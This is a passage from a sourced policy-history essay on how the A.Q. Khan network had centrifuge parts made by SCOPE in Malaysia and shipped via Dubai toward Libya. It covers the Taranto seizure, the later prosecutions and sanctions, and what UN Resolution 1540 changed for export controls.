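South Africa had experienced people, but it had also built nuclear weapons and given them up, and the network reportedly feared that this history would bring scrutiny. Yet Tradefin was already working on the pipework, and the flow-forming machine, which was far more suspicious than an aluminium lathe, was in the country for most of 2001, so the fear, if real, cannot have applied to everything. Perhaps the network thought that a new factory with dozens of employees would attract more notice than a friend's existing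 workshop.

Malaysia was the remaining option. Tahir took a business plan to a company there and presented the components as parts for the oil and gas industry. The company became Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in December 2001, and its factory at Shah Alam later made 14 types of component. Its contract covered about 15 per cent of the parts in the Libyan order.

The network may not have moved from the Turkish plan to Malaysia as neatly as the participants later suggested. Police found a note dated 10 March 2001, allegedly signed by Griffin, which recommended a type of machining centre that SCOPE later installed. Either the network was considering Malaysia while it was still pursuing the Turkish plan, or it chose the equipment before it chose the country. People who explain their decisions afterwards tend to make them sound more orderly than they were.

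### Why Malaysia?

Of the possible reasons the network chose Malaysia, weak export law is the most relevant to policy. Malaysia's police concluded that the country's law did not control SCOPE's components, and Albright and Hinderstein write that the network exploited the country's weak export controls. The network benefited because SCOPE did not need an export licence, so no Malaysian official had occasion to ask who the final user was.

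Weak laws, however, are a poor predictor of where the network went. Salisbury points out that many states had equally little regulation but the network never chose them. A rough count supports him. In 2005 the Zangger Committee had 35 members, and the United Nations had 156 other member states. The IAEA's list of countries involved in the Libyan order includes eight of the 35 (nearly a quarter) but only five of the 156 (about three per cent).

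This count mostly reflects industrial capacity, since the committee's members are the states able to supply nuclear goods, so it does not show that controls attract smugglers. Light oversight could still have decided the choice among countries with similar workshops, and the reported worry about South Africa supports this possibility. But that worry, like the one about work permits in Dubai, was about being noticed, and neither depended much on the content of export control law.

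Malaysia's industry was good enough, and the network had reason to know it, because a company near SCOPE had made the aluminium rotors for Libya's earlier order. Still, SCOPE's new factory needed surprisingly little from Malaysia. SCOPE had no production facility until 2001. Most of its main machines came from Britain and France, its aluminium from a German-owned supplier in Singapore, and its technical consultant, Tinner's son Urs, from Switzerland. Malaysia provided premises, a port and about 30 staff who could do precision machining. These explain why it was a better site than Dubai, but many other countries could have offered the same.

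Tahir's personal ties narrow the possible locations much further. He married a Malaysian woman in 1998 and became a permanent resident. The Inspector General of Police reported that Tahir returned from time to time to visit his wife's family or look for business opportunities. He could therefore approach a Malaysian company as a businessman with local connections, and he had an ordinary reason to keep returning.

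The same pattern appears at the network's other sites. Wisser chose an old friend in South Africa, and Alguadis and Tinner had both reportedly known Khan since the 1980s. Because the business depended on secrecy, trusted acquaintances were probably harder to find than machine tools. This evidence is somewhat biased, because investigators often discover workshops by following people they already suspect. A supplier the network found through a trade directory would be less likely to appear in the record.

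Tahir's marriage cannot fully explain the choice of Malaysia either. If the IAEA is right that the components for 200 P-1 centrifuges reached Libya in 1997, and a Malaysian company made their rotors, the network was buying in Malaysia before Tahir married there. Business may have first taken him to the country. His contacts alone do not explain the choice, since he had a partner ready in Turkey and a much larger business in Dubai but put the factory in neither place.

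Personal ties probably brought Malaysia into consideration, its workforce made it a practical choice, and its weak laws did not prevent the work. The relative importance of these factors remains uncertain, because this was a single decision and the main witness to it, Tahir, was under investigation.

It is also hard to say what a Malaysian export control law would have achieved in 2001. A licensing requirement might have led SCOPE's managers to ask questions that Tahir could not answer. But Tahir might equally have gone back to Jireh in Turkey, or divided the aluminium work among several smaller shops, as the network had done with other parts of the plant. Either would have taken time and money, and using several shops would have added suppliers who might talk.

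## One consignment from Shah Alam to Taranto, 2001 to 2003

The aluminium parts from Malaysia are among the best-documented goods in the Libyan order. Invoices, delivery notes and a list of seized parts show their route from the metal dealer in Singapore to a port in southern Italy. Whether anyone could stop them at a given border depended on whether they were on a control list, whether any law in force there applied to them, and whether anyone there knew their end use.

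### A police inquiry close to the prime minister

The main source is the report that Malaysia's Inspector General of Police published on 20 February 2004. On 10 November 2003, CIA and British MI6 officers told the Malaysian police that centrifuge parts bound for Libya had turned up in Italy, in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. Three days later the prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, ordered an investigation.

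He had a personal interest in the result, because SCOPE belonged to Scomi Group, an oil services company that his son Kamaluddin controlled with two other investors (Business Recorder). In early February the factory's manager, Che Lokman Che Omar, said the police had first come "two or three weeks ago" (Taipei Times, 2004), which would be about two months after the tip. Malaysiakini's *Initial probe clears Scope of wrongdoing over Libya nuke link* (2004) reported that by 8 February the police had already found no criminal offence by SCOPE. Their full report followed twelve days later and ends with something close to a legal defence of the company. The police argued that SCOPE had broken no law and that most of the people involved were Europeans whose own governments had the relevant controls.

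Much of the account of who planned what comes from Tahir, whom the authorities later arrested as a threat to national security, as Dawn reported. The delivery notes and company records are better evidence. So are the aluminium invoices that the Institute for Science and International Security obtained in 2004. They confirm the outline of the police account but contradict it in a few places, mostly where it was more favourable to SCOPE.

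### A factory built for one order

The police described SCOPE as a general precision engineering firm that made vehicle parts and other components. They said the Dubai contract, worth about RM13 million ($3.4 million at the pegged exchange rate), was a one-off and not the firm's core business. But according to Dawn, the company said it had set up the factory in 2001 specifically to make components for Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai firm, in a deal that Tahir arranged. By February 2004 the manager said there were several other clients, though he would not name them.

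The price probably gave the managers little reason for suspicion. If SCOPE was to supply 15 per cent of a million parts, it would have earned about $23 for each. Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux* (RUSI, 2023) repeats a story from the memoirs of George Tenet, then head of the CIA. The agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million, and the Libyans replied that they thought the price was $200 million. Even on the lower figure, SCOPE's share was under four per cent. The network could have afforded to pay far more, but a generous price might have led someone at Scomi to question it.

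Tahir sent Urs Tinner to the factory as its technical consultant. The police date his full-time appointment to April 2002 and report, on Tahir's word, that Griffin had first been considered and found unsuitable. Tinner was already involved by November 2001, when a delivery note listed him as the contact at Prisma Wibawa, SCOPE's name until that December. The company was buying aluminium for P-2 motor housings, but the metal went to Kirag, a Swiss workshop, which machined it. The finished housings then went to Turkey, where another part of the network fitted the motors. Malaysia's role in this purchase was close to brokering, since the order was in the company's name but the metal went elsewhere.

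At Shah Alam, Tinner installed machine tools bought through his father Friedrich and through Traco, a Swiss company that his brother Marco owned. Staff told the police that he took back each drawing when they finished the part and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him, which is not very surprising because customers of precision workshops often guard their designs.

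Swiss prosecutors date Tinner's formal work for the CIA to 2003. He left in October of that year, taking his computer's hard disk and his personnel file. He left behind only a manual lathe from 1948 that nobody had used.

The manager said that he could not have known from a part what it was for, and that he had been told the work was for the oil and gas industry. Albright and Hinderstein also thought that SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the network's activities, although they were relying on the police investigation. However, in its account of the invoices, the institute names Shamsul Bahrin Rukiban, a Malaysian at SCOPE, alongside Tinner as a person in charge of buying the aluminium, though this does not show that Rukiban knew what the parts were for.

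### Three hundred tonnes of aluminium

The metal came from Bikar Metal Asia in Singapore, a subsidiary of the German supplier Bikar Metalle. The subsidiary bought from producers and brokers in Europe and Russia and delivered "preforms", partly machined tubes and rods that SCOPE cut to their final shape with computer-controlled tools. According to the police, SCOPE obtained 300 tonnes in two grades, 6061 and 6082.

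That is a large amount for a factory with 30 staff, but it was probably too little for the whole Libyan order. SCOPE made two P-2 outer casings from each tube, which weighed about 82 kilograms, judging by the dimensions on one delivery note. Casings for 10,000 centrifuges would therefore take a little over 400 tonnes, and SCOPE needed metal for its other parts as well. Casings for 5,000 centrifuges would take about 200 tonnes and leave 100 for everything else. So the contract may have been sized for Libya's original order of 5,000 machines, in which case a second contract would probably have followed. Alternatively, the police may not have counted all the metal.

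The sale looked ordinary. In March 2002 SCOPE complained about the quality of some tubes, with 15 drawings showing the faults, and Bikar asked its Swiss broker for a discount on about 20 per cent of the deliveries. The disputed metal had come from a Russian company. Such a complaint would probably reassure a supplier, because normal customers complain about faulty goods.

Grades 6061 and 6082 are common structural alloys, and the police were right that they were not controlled. But Bikar's June 2002 invoice to Tinner also covers tubes of a much stronger alloy, 7075, for the rotors of P-1 centrifuges. The police report leaves out these tubes, which, as the institute points out, are on the dual-use lists and usually need a licence. It is unclear whether anyone applied for a licence when the metal left its country of origin. Singapore's own law on strategic goods took effect only in January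 2003, after this sale.

The tubes were for the company near SCOPE. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, connects that company's rotors with Libya's 200 P-1 machines. Other parts for those machines arrived in 1997, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) notes that the set from the main supplier state lacked rotors and magnets. The Malaysian rotors may therefore have come years after the other parts. If so, they are not evidence that the network was buying in Malaysia before Tahir's marriage.

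Most of the metal was not on a control list, no law applied to it, and perhaps nobody but Tinner knew its purpose. A European licensing officer would have had grounds to ask about the 7075 tubes, though, and would have been told that they were going to a small engineering firm in Malaysia, a country with safeguards and no enrichment programme.

### Leaving Malaysia

SCOPE's records show 14 types of component, although the police elsewhere give the number as 12. The parts left in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all addressed to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. The police found no document that mentioned Libya.

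A delivery note and packing list are dated 1 August 2002, four months before the first of the four shipments. They are addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, the firm that SCOPE had named as its customer and that the police believed Griffin had once owned, but on Tinner's instructions the goods went to a third Dubai company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The date may be a mistake for August 2003, when the last shipment left, or there may have been an earlier delivery that the police did not count. The IAEA found that P-2 components began reaching Libya in large quantities in December 2002. This slightly favours an earlier delivery, since parts that left Malaysia that month could hardly have passed through Dubai and reached Libya before the month ended, but it is weak evidence because other workshops were also supplying parts.

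Sending goods to a company other than the one named on the papers is diversion, even when both are in the same city. An end-user certificate is meant to expose this sort of discrepancy. SCOPE needed no licence, so it did not have to obtain a certificate, and no official had a reason to compare the two addresses. The police found the mismatch only when they went through the documents after the seizure.

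The police gave several legal reasons why SCOPE was free to export the parts. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover them, and Malaysia had not yet signed an Additional Protocol. In the police's view, the protocol would not have covered them either, because they were "basic components" and not complete centrifuges. That last point is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list includes centrifuge housings and molecular pumps when they are especially designed for the purpose, and the protocol's annex repeats these entries. SCOPE was making both. A German or Swiss factory would have needed a licence to export the same housings.

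Whether the parts were listed therefore depended on the country they were leaving. In Malaysia, no export law covered them. According to the police account, only Tahir and Tinner knew about the arrangements for Libya.

### Dubai and the "used machinery"

The last of the four shipments ended in Taranto. A press account excerpted in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* describes five large containers leaving Malaysia in August 2003 while American satellites followed the ship. In Dubai, someone relabelled the cargo "used machinery" and moved it to the BBC China, a German-owned freighter.

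The network cannot have repacked this shipment very thoroughly in Dubai, although it is usually described as repacking goods there before sending them on. Five containers left Malaysia and investigators took five off the ship in Italy, with the parts still in wooden boxes bearing the SCOPE logo. Changing the paperwork was presumably enough. Tahir needed to worry about the boxes only if he expected someone to open a container, and Dubai's record gave him little reason to expect that.

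Sources also disagree about the paperwork. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004), the cargo was not on the ship's manifest. That may be a loose way of saying that the manifest did not mention centrifuge parts. The same article says the ship carried "thousands of centrifuges", when it carried only parts.

The police called this stage transshipment, though, as with the containers for Iran, it may have been re-export. The distinction made little practical difference because the UAE still had no law covering either.

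Tahir certainly knew the destination, but it is harder to say who else in Dubai did. The SMB Group denied any deliberate part in the trade and said that Tahir owned no share in it and had no role in its management, according to a second article in the Taipei Times (2004). The Malaysian police described him as its managing director and, with his brother, its owner. The newspaper also observed, fairly it seems, that some companies in the network sold finely machined parts without knowing where they would end up, while others forwarded secret shipments knowing exactly what they were for. A customs officer could not have told from the invoices of Aryash and Desert Electrical which kind of company each was.

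### Five containers at Taranto

Accounts differ on when the intelligence services found the shipment. In the account involving satellites, the CIA tracked it from the factory in August. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003) reports that senior American officials said at the end of 2003 that American and British intelligence had discovered the cargo in late September. The officials may have given the later date to protect a source, or they may have meant when the services learned which ship the parts were on.

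The Americans informed the German government, and together they got the shipping company to divert the BBC China shortly after it had passed through the Suez Canal. An American naval vessel escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. The ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto on 4 October 2003. By one account that Salisbury cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and American military trucks took those containers to a guarded warehouse nearby.

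The goods reached an Italian port only because of the diversion. Italy was nevertheless the only place on the route where officials are known to have acted on knowledge of what the containers held. They learned this from intelligence services, not from inspecting the cargo.

The Malaysian police published a list of what was in the containers. The last column is a simple calculation from their figures.

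| Part | Number on the parts list | Quantity seized | Quantity per casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casing | 4 | 2,208 | 1.0 |
| Molecular pump | 5 | 2,208 | 1.0 |
| Top spacer | 6 | 608 | 0.3 |
| Positioner | 8 | 10,549 | 4.8 |
| Top end | 9 | 1,680 | 0.8 |
| Crash ring | 12 | 2,208 | 1.0 |
| Stationary tube | 59 | 1,056 | 0.5 |
| Clamp holder | 73 | 400 | 0.2 |
| Flange | 77 | 4,525 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | **25,442** | |

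The total is about 2.5 per cent of the million parts in the Libyan order and about 17 per cent of what SCOPE was supposed to make. It should be taken as a minimum, since the police introduced the list as "several items" and it covers only nine of the 14 types. Even so, the seizure removed a small part of the order.

The loss looks larger when counted in whole machines. The shipment held exactly 2,208 each of casings, pumps and crash rings, enough for 22 per cent of the 10,000 centrifuges if each machine takes one. The other quantities do not match, so these were not complete sets, and SCOPE was probably sending whatever it had finished. The part numbers run up to 77, which fits the estimate of roughly 100 components in each centrifuge.

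American officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with a contract worth $3.4 million for all four shipments. They may have been thinking of what Libya was paying the network. But even if Libya had paid $200 million, all of it for parts, 2.5 per cent of the parts would be worth only about $5 million.

The officials also said that the seizure had helped push Libya into giving up its weapons programmes, a decision it announced on 19 December 2003. That may be true, though Libya had already been in secret talks about the programmes for six months when the ship reached Taranto.

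### Could an inspector have recognised the parts?

The Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized parts to experts at two government bodies, the Atomic Energy Licensing Board and the Malaysian Institute of Nuclear Technology Research. The experts said that even they found it difficult to confirm that these were centrifuge parts. The board wrote that the parts could fit "many industrial or home components" and that nobody could identify the device without seeing much more of the assembly.

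There are reasons to discount the experts' assessment. They worked for a government that wanted SCOPE to be innocent. They saw only photographs of the parts, and Malaysia had no enrichment programme in which they might have handled similar ones. A centrifuge engineer who could measure the parts and check them against drawings would surely have done better.

But a customs officer at a container port is not a centrifuge engineer either, and would normally have a packing list and perhaps ten minutes. The statement is probably about right for such an officer, and this affects what a Malaysian export law could have done. Adding casings and pumps to a control list would not have enabled officers at the port to spot them. If the law had worked at all, it would have been by obliging SCOPE to find out what it was making before it applied for a licence or decided that it did not need one. Tinner's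 habit of collecting the drawings would then have been a problem for the company.

The experts added that no one could conclude anything about the parts' use without knowing that a secret network was supplying Libya. This claim was self-serving, but it describes fairly well how the shipment was caught.

### What still reached Libya

Salisbury describes the Taranto cargo as the factory's fourth shipment, so the first three had presumably got through. IAEA inspectors who examined P-2 components in Libya in January 2004 found them in unopened boxes. The Libyans had not tried to assemble anything, and without rotors they could not have built a working machine.

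Tahir told the police that the BBC China had also been carrying "aluminium casting and dynamo" from Gunas Jireh in Turkey for Libya's own component factory. These goods had come through Dubai too, and he said they reached Libya untouched after the seizure. This surprised the police, who said that people should therefore view the whole operation "with scepticism". A simpler explanation is that the officials at Taranto, acting on what their informants had told them, asked the captain for particular container numbers and left everything else on board.

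The IAEA confirmed in a footnote to its 2004 report that the officials who stopped the ship had missed one container of P-2 components, which turned up in Libya in March 2004. The Mail & Guardian took this to mean that the container had stayed on the BBC China and gone on to Libya after the ship's release. A Reuters report carried by Business Recorder described the shipment as machinery from Turkey.

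All of these could be the same goods. Turkish workshops were fitting motors into aluminium housings for the P-2, and a policeman with no background in centrifuges might well record a motor in its housing as a casting and a dynamo. Tahir's statement that they were for the component factory would then be mistaken or dishonest. The date is harder to explain, because Taranto is a few days' sailing from Tripoli and the container took five months. Perhaps it was unloaded somewhere on the way, or it travelled on a different ship and the footnote is loosely worded. By the time it arrived, Libya had renounced its programme, and the Libyans reported the container to the IAEA themselves.

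Tahir said that about two weeks after the seizure he also arranged for another shipment, of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from Selim Alguadis, his other Turkish supplier, to pass through Dubai to Libya, and that it arrived without obstruction. His account is the only evidence for this, but he had no obvious reason to invent another offence. The Americans and British were keeping the seizure secret at the time, so customs officers in Dubai may not have known there was anything to look for.

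## What the law could reach after the seizure, 2003 to 2009

By early 2004 investigators had the Taranto cargo, Libya's disclosures and Tahir's statements to the police. The criminal cases that followed ran until 2012. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, put the number of key people in the network at more than 50. Time (2011) reported that none of the network's members was still in prison in September 2011.

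### Malaysia and Dubai

Malaysia's police had concluded that SCOPE broke no export law, and prosecutors charged neither Tahir nor anyone at the company. The government held Tahir without trial for about four years under an internal security law. In May 2005 a deputy minister said Tahir had exposed Malaysia to possible economic sanctions and to attacks by the "big powers". Blackford asked why Tahir was still a threat once the damage was done, and whether the government was keeping him from saying something more embarrassing. Asia Sentinel's *Malaysia's Neutralized Nuclear Threat* reports that the home affairs minister was still telling parliament in May 2008 that Tahir endangered national security. Malaysia released him that year.

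The detention took Tahir out of business, but no Malaysian court ever tested his account or examined what SCOPE's managers knew. Malaysia had no export offence with which to charge SCOPE. Japan could act against a supplier, and in August 2006 police in Tokyo arrested five executives of the manufacturer Mitutoyo over equipment it had sold to SCOPE.

No one is recorded as having been detained in Dubai. President Bush and the Malaysian police had publicly named SMB Computers and Gulf Technical Industries in February 2004. A newspaper article from March 2004, reprinted in the Wisconsin Project's *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2007), observed that Bush had threatened action over the Malaysian factory but had hinted at no penalty for Dubai, when the UAE was about to receive 80 American fighter aircraft. Albright and Rietz mention no trial in the UAE. The UAE government may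 have put private pressure on the companies, since the United States later listed it among the governments that had helped shut the network down, but it had no law on strategic goods under which to charge them.

### The Tinners and the CIA

Swiss investigators opened their case against Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco in early 2004. By then the family had changed sides. On 18 June 2003 they had signed a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. American officials vouched for the Tinners in private, then pressed the Swiss to treat them leniently and to leave the CIA's own agents alone. In 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, agreed not to prosecute the agents.

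The Council also secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence, about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. The official reason was that the files included detailed designs for nuclear warheads. Albright and Rietz, whose institute had assisted the Swiss prosecutors, believe the Council hoped the case would collapse. The Council may have had both motives. The case continued because copies survived in overlooked archives, and other governments and the IAEA also held copies.

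On 25 September 2012 the three men pleaded guilty under the War Materiel Act to knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme from the late 1990s to June 2003. Urs received 50 months, Marco 41 and their father a suspended sentence of two years, according to DW. The sons had already served their time in custody. (Albright and Rietz give Marco 2.4 years, probably a slip for 3.4.)

The judges accepted the bargain reluctantly. The court's president said the penalties came to about a fifth of the maximum and were too low for the guilt involved. But with so much evidence gone, a full trial might have ended in acquittal. The court gave the family's work for the CIA little weight in mitigation because it thought they had acted mainly out of fear and for money. It had evidence that they had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir. Switzerland had a law that covered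 the conduct and, in the end, a confession that the men knew what they were doing. The main obstacle to prosecuting them was the Swiss government, which was under pressure from an ally.

### Lerch and the missing witnesses

Swiss authorities arrested Gotthard Lerch in 2004 and extradited him to Germany on condition that Germany drop a treason charge. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* explains that this left charges under two export control laws, the more serious of which, the War Weapons Control Act, carried up to 15 years in prison. In October 2008 a Stuttgart court sentenced him to five and a half years after a plea bargain. He admitted supporting the production of the piping systems in South Africa. The prosecution said he charged €3.5 million, according to the Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*. He served about two years, one of them in Switzerland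 awaiting extradition.

The prosecutors had trouble getting evidence from abroad. Malaysia would not let Tahir travel to Germany and sent a written statement instead, which was inadmissible because a German defendant has the right to cross-examine his accusers. South Africa would not send Wisser or Geiges. The CIA and British intelligence were reluctant to share what they had.

Reports conflict on whether the court established that Lerch knew about Libya's weapons programme. Arms Control Today reports that the German government could not substantiate that he knew. The Jerusalem Post's *German engineer guilty of helping Libya with nukes* reports that the judge found he supplied the equipment despite knowing what Libya wanted. Perhaps the judge relied on the confession, while the diplomat who briefed Arms Control Today was referring to what prosecutors could have proved without it.

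### Convictions in South Africa

South African police searched Tradefin on 1 September 2004 and seized eleven containers of centrifuge equipment. They arrested Johan Meyer, then withdrew the charges when he agreed to testify that he had been working for Wisser's firm, Krisch Engineering. Wisser and Geiges said the pipework was for water purification. Minty, the head of South Africa's non-proliferation council, told the IAEA's board in *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network* (2007) that disproving this took an expensive investigation and that foreign governments gave uneven help.

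Wisser pleaded guilty to seven counts in September 2007. He received a fully suspended 18-year prison sentence and three years of correctional supervision, and agreed to forfeit €2.8 million and six million rand. Some reports cite the 18 years without saying that they were suspended. Geiges, who had terminal cancer, admitted five charges in February 2008 and also received a suspended sentence. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear traffic web stays secret* (2008), his plea ended a trial that prosecutors had tried to hold in secret. The newspaper had gone to court to keep the trial open.

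Blackford notes that prosecutors charged the men over the centrifuge parts under the Nuclear Energy Act, which requires a licence merely to possess such equipment, so they could act before anything left the country. SCOPE had not needed a licence of this kind.

Investigators found that the two men had supplied Pakistan with controlled nuclear equipment from 1986 to 1995. The South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Conviction of Mr G Wisser for contraventions of nuclear control regulations* (2007) lists four counts involving Pakistan, all concerning 1994 and 1995. The earlier years seem to have gone uncharged because South Africa had no suitable law until its 1994 regulations, though the age of the evidence may have mattered too.

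### Britain, the Netherlands, Turkey and Pakistan

Time reports that Britain could not prosecute Peter Griffin because British customs had approved his sales. He denies knowing that the work was for enrichment. In December 2005 a Dutch court convicted Henk Slebos of five unlicensed exports to Pakistan, which were unrelated to Libya. The goods included graphite, bearings and O-rings, and went to an institute that probably bought for Khan's laboratory. *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005) reports that the court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him and his companies €197,500.

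Turkey still had a case open in 2012, but Albright and Rietz wrote that few people expected it to lead to a prosecution. Pakistan pardoned Khan in 2004 and never let the IAEA question him. It kept him under house arrest, then lifted the restrictions on his movements within the country in 2009.

### Sixty-six spark gaps

In October 2003, Asher Karni shipped triggered spark gaps through Dubai for Humayun Khan, an Islamabad dealer who had asked him to find 200 of them. These switches are used in detonators, and hospitals also use them to break up kidney stones. Humayun Khan was not related to A.Q. Khan, and the shipment had no connection with A.Q. Khan's network.

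Karni first tried the French sales representative of PerkinElmer, the American manufacturer, who told him he would need an American export licence. Karni declined the order, then changed his mind when Khan pressed him. He bought through a broker in New Jersey and named a hospital in Soweto as the end user, according to Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005). The United States required a licence to export such devices to Pakistan but not to South Africa, and Karni used this destination exemption to avoid the licence requirement the French representative had described. Suppliers also had no system for warning one another about such informal refusals.

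An anonymous source had told American agents about the deal in July 2003, and PerkinElmer agreed to disable the devices. In October, agents tracked the first 66 from the United States to Cape Town and then through the UAE to Pakistan, according to the Justice Department's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005).

The Wisconsin Project's *Twenty Five Years of Transshipments Through the United Arab Emirates* adds that the UAE's director of customs refused an American request to detain the parcel. The March 2004 newspaper article also says UAE officials let it through "over Washington's protests", but its authors ran the Wisconsin Project, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The Justice Department mentions no request. It is also a little odd that Washington would want to stop a harmless parcel that its own agents were following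 to the buyer, though a different agency may have asked.

If the refusal did happen, ignorance cannot explain it, because the customs chief would have known what the goods were and where they were going, about as much as Italian officials knew at Taranto. He had no strategic goods law to use, and it is unclear whether ordinary customs powers would have let him hold the parcel. The refusal could therefore reflect a legal gap, a lack of will or both.

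Sources also disagree about South Africa. Mother Jones reports that no South African law prohibited exporting the devices, because the country did not make them. Blackford treats the case as one of weak enforcement by an NSG member that had a non-proliferation law, which seems more likely. In June 2005 the NSG agreed that members should consider the recipient country's own export controls when licensing dual-use goods.

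American law still applied to the goods once they were abroad, but agents could arrest Karni only because he flew to Denver for a skiing holiday. He pleaded guilty to five felonies and, in return for his help, received a 36-month sentence, below the guideline range of 87 to 108 months. In March 2005, American officials complained that the State Department was stopping agents from travelling to Pakistan to interview Humayun Khan. A grand jury indicted him in April.

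### The American sanctions of January 2009

On 12 January 2009 the United States announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies for their part in A.Q. Khan's network. The State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) sets out the measures. American agencies could not buy from them, and the government's export bank could not support sales to them. For two years they could not receive American aid or send goods to the United States. The United States also froze any property that ten of the 13 people had under its jurisdiction.

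Sanctions need no extradition, witness or trial, so they could reach people whom no court had convicted, such as Tahir, the Griffins and the Turkish supplier Selim Alguadis. But they could not imprison anyone, recover profits held elsewhere or stop other countries' firms from dealing with these people. For someone with no American business, they were mostly a public accusation. They also came five years late. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) says officials believed the network was no longer operating and hoped the sanctions would warn others.

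Two of the three companies on the list were Turkish and the third was Tradefin. Curiously, the list omits SCOPE, all the Dubai trading companies and the Tinners. The Tinners were presumably left out because of their work for the CIA.

The notice names two Malaysians, Shamsul Bahrin Rukiban of SCOPE and Shah Hakim Zain, the chief executive of SCOPE's parent company. The United States determined that both had contributed "with requisite knowledge", which contradicts the Malaysian police, but the notice gives no evidence. Shah Hakim contested the sanctions, and the United States lifted them in July 2011. It lifted those on Tahir in December 2019, according to Visual Compliance (2019).

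### Which failures could a universal duty have changed?

Since April 2004, Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to control such exports. The table groups the cases by their main obstacle, with an assessment of whether such a duty would have made a difference if it had already been in force and honestly applied.

| Case | Main obstacle | Effect of a universal duty |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE in Malaysia | No law covering the parts | Large |
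| Trading companies in Dubai | No law on strategic goods | Large, if it covered free zones and re-export |
| Griffin in Britain | Law did not cover his role in the sales | Some, if it covered brokering |
| Spark gaps in Dubai | No law, or unwillingness | Uncertain |
| Lerch in Germany | Proof of knowledge | Small |
| Tinners in Switzerland | Unwillingness | None |
| Khan in Pakistan | Unwillingness | Little or none |

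The wording of the duty matters because a Dubai law limited to goods made in the UAE would have caught nothing, and one limited to goods leaving the UAE would have missed Griffin if he arranged to ship a machine directly from Spain to Libya.

A licensing requirement partly avoids the need to prove what an exporter knew. Slebos's offence was shipping without a licence, so the Dutch court did not have to establish what Pakistan would do with an O-ring. Had Malaysia listed centrifuge housings, prosecutors could have asked whether SCOPE had a licence, which is much easier to answer than whether its managers believed the story about oil and gas. This works only for listed goods, because catch-all controls on unlisted goods again depend on what the exporter knew.

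Unwillingness to act is the hardest obstacle to change. Pakistan was very unlikely to try a national hero because of a UN resolution. A duty to pass export controls would not have brought Tahir to Stuttgart either, and at most would have made refusing to send him more embarrassing.

### The poor record of states that had laws

One could object that new export control laws in Dubai and Kuala Lumpur might have achieved little. Switzerland, Germany and Britain were experienced suppliers that had had such controls for years, and they still failed to stop or properly punish their own citizens. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Swiss government approved the sale of enrichment components by a company called VAT, reasoning that only complete centrifuges were banned. Malaysia's police made much the same argument about SCOPE.

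The objection is largely right about punishment. Tahir, held in a country where he had broken no export law, spent about as long in custody as Urs Tinner and twice as long as Lerch. The Swiss convictions seem unlikely to have been a strong deterrent, though Albright and Rietz think they were, because the sentences added no prison time for the Tinners, who had taken in more than 25 million francs.

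The power to stop goods is separate from the power to punish people, and South Africa had it more clearly than Malaysia did. South Africa's controls were poor, and its officials learned about Tradefin only from foreign investigators. Once they knew, they had the power to search the workshop, keep eleven containers in the country and turn its owner into a witness. The Malaysian authorities received their tip in November 2003. Even if it had come a year earlier, it is unclear what export control grounds they would have had for holding SCOPE's boxes at the port.

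## Resolution 1540, the hub states' new laws and where the trade went, 2004 to 2026

On 28 April 2004, about ten weeks after Malaysia's police published their report on SCOPE, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which required every state to control exports. All 15 Council members, including Pakistan, voted for it, according to the meeting record (UN Security Council, 2004). The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members, including those with no vote on the Council.

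### What every state must control

Paragraphs 1 and 2 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* deal with non-state actors, meaning people or organisations not acting under the lawful authority of a state. Governments must not help them acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must prohibit them from trying and others from assisting or financing them. It is debatable whether Khan fits the definition, since it is still unclear how much authority he had from Pakistan's government. This hardly matters for the hub states, because paragraph 3 requires domestic controls against proliferation in general, so it also covers a Dubai trader who sells to the Libyan government.

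Paragraph 3(d) is the most important part for a hub. It requires states to have laws controlling export, transit, transshipment and re-export. States must also control the funds and services behind such shipments, including financing and transport, set up end-user controls, and have criminal or civil penalties for violations.

Paragraph 3(c) of Resolution 1540 requires states to use border controls and law enforcement against illicit trafficking and brokering, "in accordance with their national legal authorities and legislation". A government with no law on brokers could take that phrase to mean that it has little to do, though this reading would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

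The controls must cover "related materials", meaning goods and technology that could be used for such weapons and that appear either in the relevant treaties and multilateral arrangements or on a national control list. A state with no list of its own must therefore still control the items covered by those treaties and arrangements. SCOPE's casings and pumps were on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list, so on a natural reading Malaysia would have had to control them if the resolution had been in force in 2002, even though it had never joined the group. Most of the aluminium would still have needed no permit. Paragraph 6 only "calls upon" states to draw up their own lists "when necessary", which is weaker than the "decides" of paragraph 3.

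The resolution makes no exception for countries that make no nuclear goods, so on paper it ended Malaysia's and the UAE's informal exemption from obligations. It does not address destination exemptions, which exporting states can still grant.

The resolution also leaves each state to judge what controls are "appropriate" and "effective", and it sets no penalty for a state that does nothing. It created a committee to receive national reports, the first due within six months, and invited richer states to help those that lacked laws, experience or money.

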